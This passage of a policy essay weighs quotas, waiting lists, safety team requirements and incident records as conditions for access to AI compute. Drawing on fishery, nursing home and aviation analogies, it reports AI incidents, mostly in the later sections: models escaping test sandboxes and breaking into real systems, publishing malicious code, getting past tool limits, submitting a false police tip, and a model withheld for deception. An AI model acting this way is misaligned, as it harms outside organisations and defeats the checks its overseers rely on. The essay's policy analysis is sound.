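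An old baseline also excludes recent arrivals. When British Columbia introduced quotas for groundfish trawlers in 1997, it based them on catches from 1986 to 1989, which annoyed owners who had joined since. In AI, where a leading company may be only a few years old, an eight-year-old baseline would exclude much of the industry.

Costello and Grainger propose reverse-grandfathering, which gives a firm fewer free rights the more it caught before the scheme began. In the best version they found for the high seas, every firm starts with rights worth $809,000 and loses $300 for each tonne of past catch. A firm that caught 500 tonnes would receive rights worth $659,000, and one that caught 2,000 tonnes, $209,000.

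A penalty of $660 a tonne would in theory make firms fish exactly as much as they should, even with no regulation in force. But a firm can refuse the free rights, fish as it likes until the scheme begins, and then buy every right it needs at the market price. The most productive firms lose most under the formula, so they have the strongest reason to refuse. If the penalty were $660 and there were no fixed payment, all 4,898 firms would refuse. The lower penalty is a compromise that leads more of them to accept the free rights.

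In the simulation, 81 per cent of firms are better off under reverse-grandfathering than with no regulation. The other 19 per cent are the most productive, and Costello and Grainger warn that these firms might have enough political power to stop the scheme. The largest AI developers would oppose a similar rule, because they would have the most to lose from a formula that rewarded restraint.

Companies will produce more of whatever a government counts once they expect it to affect their access. How much harm this does depends on what the government counts. Fishing more to build up a catch history depletes the stock. If developers expected the government to count safety research, some would do more of it, which could be useful, though others would only relabel their product work. A regulator should avoid counting training runs or models released, because a race to accumulate them would bring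 forward the risks the rule was meant to reduce.

### Shares that expire

A company can keep a right based on its history after it stops the conduct that earned it. Chile addressed this in four fisheries, starting with squat lobster and black cod in 1992, by making shares of the catch expire gradually. The government first auctioned 90 or 100 per cent of the total catch. Each share lasts ten years and shrinks by a tenth of its original size every year, and the government auctions the part it takes back. A company that starts with 10 per cent of the catch has 9 per cent after one year and nothing after ten, unless it keeps buying shares.

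Estonia adopted a similar scheme in 2001, allocating 90 per cent of the catch to firms according to their fishing history and auctioning the other 10 per cent. Each firm's share shrank by a tenth of what remained each year, so a firm that bought nothing would still have had about 35 per cent of its original share after ten years.

The annual auctions let newcomers in without a queue, but they favoured buyers with money. In Estonia, owners of larger boats could make more from the same quota, so they outbid the others and the industry became more concentrated. They also raised considerable revenue for the state, and fishing companies pressured the government until it abandoned the auctions. Russia ran a similar system in its Far East from 2001 to 2003. The industry's profits fell and its debts grew, illegal fishing may have increased, and the government dropped the auctions in 2004. Lynham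 writes that Chile's system appears to work well, but Chile has not used auctions for later catch shares.

Over half of the fisheries that auctioned some of their shares later changed their allocation method, compared with 41 per cent of those that used catch history and none of those that gave equal shares. Lynham cautions that such figures cannot show what caused the changes. Equal shares, for instance, were most common where boats had similar catches, so there was less to argue about.

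The holder of an expiring share must keep paying, but this shows only that the holder has money. A regulator could adapt the idea by cutting every developer's computing allowance by a tenth each year and restoring that tenth to developers that had kept up their safety work. Like a short suspension, losing a tenth of the allowance would be a milder penalty than permanent exclusion but easier to impose.

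Under British Columbia's groundfish quota system, the government keeps back 20 per cent of the total catch for programmes with public aims, including supporting sustainable fishing and making sure that crew members are treated fairly.

### Apprentices and waiting lists in Maine

Access to Maine's lobster fishery depends on personal qualifications instead of tradable rights. The Maine Legislature's *Apprentice program* requires newcomers to spend at least two years gaining practical experience. A graduate cannot buy a retiring holder's licence and usually has to join a waiting list.

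Maine has seven lobster zones, each with its own council. The Maine Legislature's *Limited-entry zones* sets out how a council can restrict entry. The council first surveys the zone, then proposes an exit ratio, which is the number of licences or trap tags that people must give up before the state issues a new one. The marine resources commissioner makes the final decision and may choose a different ratio, but cannot begin the process without a proposal from the council.

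The ratio of exits to entries has a large effect on the wait. Suppose 30 people are on a list and ten licence holders leave each year. If one person may enter for each who leaves, the last person on the list waits three years. If five must leave for each who enters, the wait is 15 years, and the fleet loses eight boats a year.

In Zone B, in eastern Maine, the ratio was five to one. The council asked licence holders in 2013 whether to change it to three to one, and 63 per cent of those who replied wanted to keep five to one, according to Fishermen's Voice's *New Flexibility in Lobster Entry Programs to Nudge Wait Lists*. Saving Seafood reported that when the council of the last open zone polled its 936 licence holders on making newcomers wait, eight of the nine districts voted in favour. Most people on Zone B's waiting list already worked as sternmen, the hired hands on other people's boats,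 according to National Fisherman's *Maine's lobster waiting list debate continues*, but the Zone B survey was for licence holders. Consulting licence holders in this way gives them considerable influence over who may compete with them, a form of what economists call regulatory capture.

The Sun Journal reported that 274 apprentices were waiting statewide in 2019, 55 of whom had waited more than ten years. In March 2025 Beau Jeffery, a 29-year-old sternman who had worked on other people's boats for 14 years, told legislators that 26 people were waiting in Zone G alone, some for as long as 15 years.

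Jeffery was supporting the Maine Legislature's *An Act to Change the Waiting List System for Commercial Lobster* (2025), a bill that would have overridden the councils and set every exit ratio at one to one. The House Republican leader, Billy Bob Faulkingham (2025), backed it in *Testimony in support of LD 336*. The commissioner, Patrick Keliher (2025), opposed it. Jarod Bray (2025) also opposed it on behalf of the Maine Lobstermen's Association, defending the councils as a way to give lobstermen a voice. The committee voted against the bill a week after the hearing, and it was dead by 20 March, according to FastDemocracy's *An Act To Change The Waiting List System For Commercial Lobster* (2025).

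Licence holders have reasons besides self-interest to be cautious about admitting more people. At the 2019 hearing, on a bill to license apprentices who had waited ten years, one lobsterman described losing a tooth when a tangled line snapped and sent a hook into his face. The Lobstermen's Association was also negotiating with federal regulators, who wanted less fishing gear in the water to protect endangered right whales. Admitting more people would have made that harder.

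Maine once had more than 7,000 commercial lobster licence holders, and about half as many people now fish actively, according to the Bangor Daily News (2025). The newspaper also mentions climate change, heavier regulation and competition for space at sea, so the decline is not evidence of what the waiting lists did.

### Who can skip the queue

Maine's law exempts people who start early from waiting for a licence. Someone who finishes the apprenticeship before turning 18 can obtain one in any zone. The age limit is 20 for those who also have a high school diploma, and 23 for certain students who logged fishing time as minors and are continuing their education. The Harpswell Anchor's *Lobsters remain plentiful in Maine, but outside forces cast uncertainty on industry* quotes an observer who sees a fair number of young people entering this way, through student licences.

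However, a student needs a working lobsterman as a sponsor, and a child from a fishing family can find one more easily. One fourth-generation lobsterman told the 2019 hearing about a son who had moved out of state as a small child. When the son came back as an adult and wanted to fish, he faced a wait of about ten years. The queue is therefore hardest on young adults who discovered the trade late or missed the chance to train as children.

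It can be as hard on older people. The Portland Press Herald reported that a 50-year-old sternman, then one of 302 people on the waiting list, had calculated that he would be nearly 80, or dead, before his turn came.

A sternman can earn a wage on another boat while he waits, but a new AI company could not survive ten years without the computing power it needed, and its founders would probably take jobs with an existing developer. Exemptions like Maine's would favour people with industry connections, such as former employees of the large developers, over outsiders. A regulator that had to ration large clusters could limit these effects by drawing lots among the first-time applicants that met the safety requirements.

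The waiting list also makes a lost licence hard to replace. To renew in a zone with limited entry, a lobsterman must generally have held a licence there the year before. Someone who lets it lapse usually has to apply as a newcomer, so in a zone with a 15-year queue, a missed year could end a career. Maine also suspends licences when holders fail to file required reports, which makes access depend directly on a continuing duty.

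A shorter queue would be fairer to newcomers but would weaken this threat, because an excluded lobsterman could soon return. The regulator could avoid this trade-off by admitting new developers as soon as they meet the requirements, but imposing a wait of several years on those that lost access for neglecting them.

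## A standing safety team as a condition of access

Before a regulator can shut out a developer for neglecting its safety work, it has to say how much work is enough. The law could set a minimum for a standing safety team's headcount, or for its share of the company's spending or computing power. The law could also give the team authority to delay a release.

Careless developers would pay for a team as readily as careful ones, so the requirement is worth having only if the team makes models safer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a general reason to expect this. He argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well the developer can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz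 (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend) and complains that Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it. Amodei's list shows that safety staff have useful work to do, but it doesn't show how much danger would remain if they did it well.

A developer could also satisfy any of the four requirements on paper while doing little:

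| What the rule counts | How a regulator would measure it | How a developer could comply in name only | What would expose that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Payroll records, as full-time posts over the year | Give product engineers safety titles, or hire people and leave them idle | Daily payroll data, samples of each person's work |
| Share of spending | Audited accounts, split by project | Book product work as safety, or move other research to an affiliate | Fixed definitions, comparison with earlier years |
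| Share of compute | Logs of which team ran each job, in chip-hours | Run pointless jobs, or train products under the safety team's name | Spot checks of what the largest jobs produced |
| Authority to delay | A written procedure and a log of objections | Appoint a compliant head, or ignore the team's advice | Dated test results, release dates, staff testimony |

### Existing duties and a proposed minimum

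Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice promise that their management will give the people responsible for systemic risk enough resources for the job. The Code lists staff, money, information and computing power, so it covers three of the four measures in some form, but it sets no amounts. Two companies with similar models could assign 20 and 200 people to the work, and each could call its number appropriate.

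CSET considers the safety chapter as a whole far ahead of what the industry was already doing. The record-keeping duty may prove more useful than the resource duty. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must keep detailed records of their safety and risk management for at least ten years. An official could use those records to see whether a team had shrunk.

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety. The one-third figure expresses a priority and was not calculated from how much risk the money would remove. The paper did not make it a condition of access to anything.

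A "very large" developer under the July FRONTIER Act had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, so spending a third of that on safety would take at least $1.1 billion a year. If several companies had to spend that much at once, they would probably run out of experienced safety researchers to hire, and much of the money would go to computing power or people new to the field.

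Amodei's outline for a law has five headings: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and slower development in general. None of them is a minimum for safety staff or spending.

### Counting people

Payroll records make headcount the easiest of the four to measure, but someone has to decide which employees count as safety staff. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* that the number of people there working on the safety of human-level AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. Later that year Lilian Weng, who was leaving as head of OpenAI's safety systems group, said that group alone had more than 80 people. The figures are compatible because Weng's group also worked on everyday problems such as misuse of OpenAI's products. OpenAI would have failed to meet a legal minimum of 50 under the narrow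 definition but met it under the broad one.

Nursing homes offer a test of what happens when a law forces employers to hire. In 2024 US regulators set a national minimum of 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day. A federal judge in Texas struck down the main provisions in April 2025, and the government repealed them that December. No home had to meet the hourly minimum before then, so the evidence comes from older state laws.

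Chen and Grabowski (2015), in *Intended and unintended consequences of minimum staffing standards for nursing homes*, studied minimum staffing laws in California and Ohio. Nursing hours per resident rose by 5 per cent on average. The laws counted all nursing staff equally towards the minimum, so homes hired mostly aides, who cost less than qualified nurses, and cut workers who did not count. Even so, inspectors found fewer severe violations, and residents did better on certain conditions that need intensive nursing.

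Other researchers disagree about whether residents benefited. Matsudaira (2014), in *Government Regulation and the Quality of Health Care*, found that California's law had no detectable effect on the quality of care, although many homes had hired more staff. Lin (2014), in *Revisiting the relationship between nurse staffing and quality of care in nursing homes*, used changes in the law in eight states and found that additional registered nurses improved care substantially, while additional aides made no measurable difference. This may explain why Matsudaira found no effect.

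These studies are stronger evidence than the finding about paid forest guards in Kumaon, because they follow the same homes before and after a law imposed on them. They suggest that a mandate can raise quality if it specifies the right staff, but that employers will otherwise hire whoever satisfies it most cheaply. An AI company required to employ 100 safety staff could fill most posts with junior people who check whether chatbots are polite. The law would have to reserve some posts for researchers able to investigate the most serious risks, and officials would have to judge who qualified.

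Comparing a safety team requirement to nurse staffing rules makes the requirement look more effective than it is. An extra nurse can prevent bedsores by turning a bedridden patient, but an extra safety researcher may spend two years on an idea that fails.

The government used to rely on staffing figures that nursing homes reported themselves for the two weeks before an inspection. Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski (2019), in *Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable, Often Below CMS Expectations*, instead used daily payroll records from more than 15,000 homes and found that staffing rose before and during the yearly inspection and fell afterwards. More than half of the homes met the staffing level the government expected of them on fewer than one day in five. Payroll records would also reveal whether an AI company had assembled a safety team for its auditor, but only if the company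 moved people on and off the payroll. They would not show that researchers who kept their safety titles were spending their days on products.

### Counting money

A spending rule avoids the problem of cheap recruits, since a developer that hired juniors would have to hire more of them or spend the difference on something else. But accountants could adjust both the safety budget and the total.

Suppose a developer spends $6 billion a year on AI research, of which $300 million, or 5 per cent, goes to safety. A new law then requires it to spend a third on safety. The developer reclassifies $1.2 billion of work on product reliability and cybersecurity as safety, and moves $1.5 billion of other research to an affiliate that the law does not cover. It has started no new projects, but it now reports $1.5 billion of safety spending out of $4.5 billion, which meets the requirement.

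An auditor could catch the transfer to the affiliate by comparing the accounts with the previous year's. The reclassification is harder to challenge because some of the reclassified work would serve safety. Better cybersecurity, for example, protects both trade secrets and dangerous models from theft. A regulator could count only work with no commercial use, but that would exclude some of the most valuable safety research.

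Companies also have little reason to publish comparable figures. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI's risks and informing the public about them. The phrase covers staff time, money and public advocacy together, and a reader can't tell whether it means a tenth or a half.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

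Safety researchers need chips to test models and to train experimental ones, and a company short of chips has to take them from other work. The share of compute a company gives its safety team is therefore a better sign of its priorities than a job title. OpenAI made the best-known promise of such a share in July 2023, when it announced a Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Over that period, OpenAI promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had already secured.

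Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told *Fortune* that it did not receive the promised computing power (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*). They said leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, even though the team never came close to using the promised amount. Nobody had given the researchers a clear method for calculating the 20 per cent.

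The wording could mean very different amounts of computing power. Suppose a company has 100 units when it makes such a promise, and its capacity doubles every year. If the team keeps 20 units throughout, its share falls from 20 per cent in the first year to 2.5 per cent in the fourth. If the 20 units are a total to use over four years, the team gets 5 a year, and its share falls from 5 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. If the promise is 20 per cent of current capacity, the team gets 160 units in the fourth year. A law would have to choose among these readings, and only under the last does the team's computing power grow with the models it has to examine.

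Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo, 2026). OpenAI dissolved the team within days and moved its remaining members to other groups. In October 2024 it disbanded a second team, which advised on the company's readiness for human-level AI. In February 2026 it disbanded a third, the small mission alignment team, and described the change as a routine reorganisation.

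A company can have good reasons to spread safety researchers across its product groups, so closing a team does not prove that its work stopped, and a rule that barred reorganisation would be a mistake. The compute promise is a clearer failure because it included a specific figure, and the intended recipients reported that they did not get the chips. OpenAI lost two prominent researchers and some goodwill but kept access to everything it needed to train models.

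### What Anthropic measured in one week

Anthropic published the most recent figure in September 2026, when it estimated that safety work had taken about 6 per cent of the computing power the company used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research done by AI systems took about 12 per cent.

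Anthropic, which has long presented itself as the cautious company, was thus using about 6 per cent of its research compute for safety. It would have to multiply that share by more than five to reach a third. But Bengio and colleagues were referring to budgets, and safety research may need more people and fewer chips than training does, so Anthropic's share of spending on safety could be well above 6 per cent. The figure also covers only one week, and a single large training run could have changed it a good deal.

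Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that outside evaluators based at the company monitor figures like these. Software that assigns chips to jobs can record who ran what and for how long, and a company would find it difficult to invent a year of records that agreed with its electricity use and its other teams' logs. But the records only show that the safety team ran a job. A developer could run the same worthless experiment a thousand times or train its next product under the safety team's name, so the evaluators would have to pick some of the largest jobs and ask to see the results.

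Publishing the results may be harder than collecting them, because details of how a developer uses its chips can help its rivals. METR found in its November assessment that much of the evidence Anthropic had removed was open to several interpretations, even for researchers who had seen it in full. A regulator could receive the compute figures in confidence and publish only whether the developer had met its minimum. Outsiders would then have to trust the regulator's judgement about what counted as safety work.

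### Authority to delay a release

A well-funded safety team can still have no influence. In mid-February 2025, senior members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that a model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, might help people make biological weapons without the right safeguards. The release was days away and competitors were rushing out their own models, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. Anthropic released the model on 24 February, after concluding that it did not need the company's stricter level of protection. To the company's credit, the warning reached the person in charge. But an outsider who knows only the dates cannot tell whether further tests had reassured the team or the company had overruled it.

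Most large developers say in writing that they will halt releases or development in some circumstances. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies. Nine of the policies set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Six do both (those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft), and Cohere's does neither.

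California's S.B. 53 gives these promises some force by requiring large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. But all twelve policies allow for revision, so a company can change an inconvenient condition and then proceed. In *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Ayobami (2025) points to a footnote in an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, under which the company might lower its required safeguards if a rival reached the same danger level without them. He also notes that companies largely report to their own internal bodies. Google DeepMind's safety council, for instance, reviews how the company carries out its framework. Ayobami wants the law to specify what a developer must do at each level of risk, instead of letting companies say only that they might pause.

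OpenAI has accepted something closer to a binding veto. When it restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that the safety committee of its nonprofit's board could require changes to a model or halt its release. The committee consists of board members, so it depends on safety staff to tell it when there is a reason to act.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it showed more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

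OpenAI gave up a planned launch because of tests that no US law required the model to pass. Its safety staff, budget and chips would have been the same if it had ignored the results, so the first three measures could not have shown which decision it made. The case is weaker evidence that the safety team had the power to stop the launch. Executives may have made the decision themselves, and they had other reasons to be careful, since an AI agent that exceeds its instructions is a poor product and public concern about safety was unusually high that month.

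### Two resignations

Much of that concern followed a resignation at Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. On 8 September he announced that he was leaving the industry and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) stresses that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate for the competitive pressure around it, but did not call it fake.

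His direct evidence about Anthropic came from only four months there. He told Mills (2026) in *Scoop* that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but he expected it to, because a company under pressure to race has to "skip steps in the oversight process".

In its official reply, as paddo reports it, Anthropic referred to some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, went further, writing that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was "not clearly on track" to do so.

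Hubinger's admission matters more to premise 3 than Coxon's accusation does. Anthropic has a real safety team with capable staff, but the head of its alignment research doubts that the work will be ready in time. A law that made every developer copy Anthropic's team might reduce many smaller dangers but leave the largest one unsolved.

*OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) says that by early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Robinson's job gave him a closer view of safety decisions than Coxon had, but no one can check either side's account from a short public exchange.

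Under a headcount rule, Robinson's departure would have counted as one vacancy and Coxon's would not have counted, because pretraining researchers are not safety staff. But departing employees can describe things that aren't in payroll data, such as whether managers read the safety team's reports. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and said he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. Colleagues with more to lose may keep quiet. A regulator could confidentially interview everyone who leaves a safety post, and forbid companies to cancel former employees' shares because of what they tell officials.

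### The measure that is hardest to fake

Authority to delay is the hardest of the four to fake, because using it is expensive and outsiders can see the result. In the earlier example, a two-week delay cost a developer about as much as its safety team did in a year, while changing job titles costs almost nothing. A company could fake a delay by announcing an unrealistically early date and then moving to the date it had always intended, but it would struggle to make the dated test results consistent with a real delay.

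A breach of the safety team's authority is also easier to prove in court than a disputed timesheet. If the head of safety signs an objection and the company releases the model without resolving it, the regulator can prove the breach with the signed objection and the release record. The law could let the regulator suspend access on that evidence alone.

The weakness is that a team that never objects leaves no such evidence. A company could appoint a head of safety who approves everything, or dismiss one who objects. The law would therefore have to require the company to explain any dismissal to the regulator, and embedded evaluators would have to compare the team's approvals with the underlying tests. The team's authority should cover internal use as well as release.

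Share of compute comes second, since machines record it and every chip given to safety is one that product teams cannot use. It also complements a veto, because a safety team needs chips to run the tests that would justify an objection. A minimum share of current research compute would adjust to a developer's size, whereas a fixed headcount would burden small firms most. Anthropic's 6 per cent is the only recent figure available as a starting point, and there is no evidence yet that it is enough.

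## Incident history as a condition of access

A regulator could also use each developer's incident history, the record of its reported failures and near misses, to decide who keeps access to the largest clusters. This would require a demanding form of Premise 4, because the regulator would have to know what had gone wrong inside a company, and often only the company could know that.

### What the law counts as an incident

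California's S.B. 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", and the July text of the FRONTIER Act used the term more broadly. The table compares the statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), with the bill from the U.S. House of Representatives. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

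| | California S.B. 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to the weights | Only if death or bodily injury results | Always |
| The developer loses control of a model | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Always |
| A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm | Yes | Yes |
| A model deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test meant to provoke this | If it shows materially higher catastrophic risk | The same |
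| Who must report | Any frontier developer | Any frontier developer |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |

Both texts define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

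The injury requirement leaves a large gap in the California law. If someone stole a copy of a frontier model, the developer would not have to report the theft under that heading until somebody was hurt. A large developer that fails to report an incident can be fined up to $1 million per violation, according to *California SB 53*, a guide by the law firm Nelson Mullins. The FRONTIER Act would have set the same maximum but counted each day as a separate violation.

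Neither text creates a record that could be used to decide access. A cloud company, for example, could not look up a customer's history before renting it a cluster. California exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised totals. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's register entry for the California Office of Emergency Services. The FRONTIER Act would also have kept the reports confidential, with anonymised summaries from 2028.

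### How little a clean record proves

Even a complete and honest record would say little about serious incidents, because they are rare. Suppose they occur at random, at an average rate of λ a year. The chance of seeing none in n years is

e^(−λn)

At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a clean record rules out any rate that would have produced such a record less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives λn = 3.0, so the highest rate still consistent with the record is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) explained this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

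| Years without a serious incident | Highest yearly rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.3 |
| 30 | 0.1 |
| 300 | 0.01 |

A developer that has gone three years without a serious incident could still average one a year and have been lucky. To show that its rate was below one in a hundred years, it would need a record of about 300 years without one.

Comparing developers by their incident records is not much easier. A careless developer that has a serious incident every five years on average has a 55 per cent chance of going three years without one. A careful developer that averages one incident a century has a 97 per cent chance. The careful developer is therefore less than twice as likely to have a clean three-year record, so such a record is weak evidence for a decision worth billions of dollars.

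The calculation also assumes that the rate stays constant and that the developer notices every incident. Frontier models change so much in three years that a clean record with old models may not apply to new ones. If the developer notices only half of its incidents, the limit doubles, so three years with no noticed incidents rule out only rates above two a year.

Near misses can help in comparing developers because they are more common than actual incidents. Suppose one developer has 12 near misses in a year and another, running a similar number of AI agents, has 40. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 7, so a gap of 28 is good evidence, after only one year, that their underlying rates differ.

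Estimating the risk of catastrophe from near misses is harder. If one near miss in 50 became a serious incident, the two developers would average 0.24 and 0.8 serious incidents a year. Nobody knows the actual ratio for AI, and it probably differs by type of failure. A model that often fills in web forms without permission may be no more likely than others to help someone build a weapon. Near misses are therefore more useful for finding faults to fix than for ranking companies.

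### Anthropic's search of its own records

The number of near misses on record also depends on how hard a company looks for them. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Two days later Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which the company's model Claude could have reached the internet. Across six of those runs, there were three separate incidents in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems. The tests were hacking exercises in which Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. In one run, Claude published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems downloaded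 and ran it in about an hour.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations when it published its account on 30 July, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The search missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August, after discovering a set of transcripts it had overlooked while preparing material for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An automated scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and that review found nothing else as serious.

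A company that had checked a random 1 per cent of the original 141,006 runs would have had about a 6 per cent chance of reading any of the six. It would probably have reported no incidents, even with the same models and the same faulty test environment.

On 9 October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed a group of less serious cases. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It had also used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact, and that it had notified each agency and briefed the White House.

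One of the agencies was the Philadelphia police. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, a model told to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent the department a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to officers, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026).

Anthropic did not find out until 28 September that one of its AI models had submitted a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police's unsolved murder website, according to Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026). CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) that the company told the police on 7 October. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

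Anthropic learned of the tip 72 days after it was made, and the notification came nine days later. California's 15-day deadline starts at discovery, so Anthropic would have met it if the law had covered the case, but it would have missed the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline. Neither deadline would have pressured the company to discover the tip sooner, and the police complained mostly about that delay.

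The California law probably covered none of these events, including the break-ins, because nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. A developer could therefore have had all of these failures and still had an empty official record in California. The FRONTIER Act might have covered some of them as a loss of control, a term it did not define.

If access had depended on a low incident count, Anthropic would have damaged its own position by searching its transcripts for incidents, and a rival that never searched would have looked safer. OpenAI would also have had a reason not to disclose the Hugging Face incident, and without that disclosure Anthropic might not have started its search.

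### When reports cost money

Employers have long faced a similar temptation with workplace injuries. Workers' compensation insurance pays for injured employees' treatment and lost wages, and in most US states a larger employer's premium rises with its past claims, which insurers call experience rating. An employer can therefore lower its premium either by making work safer or by having fewer injuries reported.

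In *Determinants of Firm Workplace Health and Safety and Claims Management Practices*, Thomason and Pozzebon (2002) found that experience-rated companies in Quebec did more to prevent injuries and also managed claims more aggressively. A fall in claims after a government introduces experience rating therefore does not by itself show that fewer people were hurt.

In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, surveyed health practitioners who treat injured workers. More than a third had been pressured to provide too little treatment so that the employer would not have to record an injury. The GAO's report, *Enhancing OSHA's Records Audit Process Could Improve the Accuracy of Worker Injury and Illness Data*, noted that employers feared higher insurance costs and losing bids for new contracts. A client that turns away contractors with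 high injury rates is applying something close to an incident-history rule.

Hidden injuries matter more because firms hide different shares of them. Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008), in *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting*, compared the official injury logs of 38 construction companies with medical claims from the same workplaces. Companies with a good safety climate, where workers thought management took safety seriously, had left out 47 per cent of the injuries they should have logged, compared with 81 per cent for companies with a poor climate.

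At those rates, a good company with 10 injuries would log about 5, and a bad company with 20 would log about 4. A regulator who trusted the logs would choose the bad company. The study is small and covers only one industry, but it suggests that a low count can be a sign of a worse company.

AI developers would have more at stake than builders. Earlier sections used $5 billion a year as a rough value for access, so if each report of a serious incident led to a one-month suspension, reporting one would cost the developer about $400 million. California's largest fine for hiding an incident is $1 million, so a developer that cared only about money would never report one, even if it was certain to be caught.

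A heavier penalty for concealment would help. If the penalty for hiding an incident were the loss of a full year's access, the same developer would report whenever it thought the chance of being caught was above about 8 per cent. If a report led to no suspension and cost only $20 million in repairs, a chance of 0.4 per cent would be enough. Reducing what a developer loses by reporting therefore makes the system much less dependent on inspectors, who may have little chance of catching an incident that even the victim has not noticed.

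### Immunity for pilots

US aviation regulators reached a similar conclusion in the 1970s. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly avoided a crash. The crew reported the incident to United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

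The Federal Aviation Administration set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes the names and publishes what it learns.

A pilot who sends a report within ten days of breaking a rule can avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation in another way. This applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime or an accident, and if the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. A finding of violation still goes on the pilot's record. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent in more than two million reports.

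This design would be hard to copy exactly. Removing names protects pilots because there are hundreds of thousands of them, but there are so few frontier developers that anyone in the industry could guess which company a detailed report described. The FAA's immunity also protects individuals, whereas an AI incident usually results from many people's decisions, and it is the company that could lose access.

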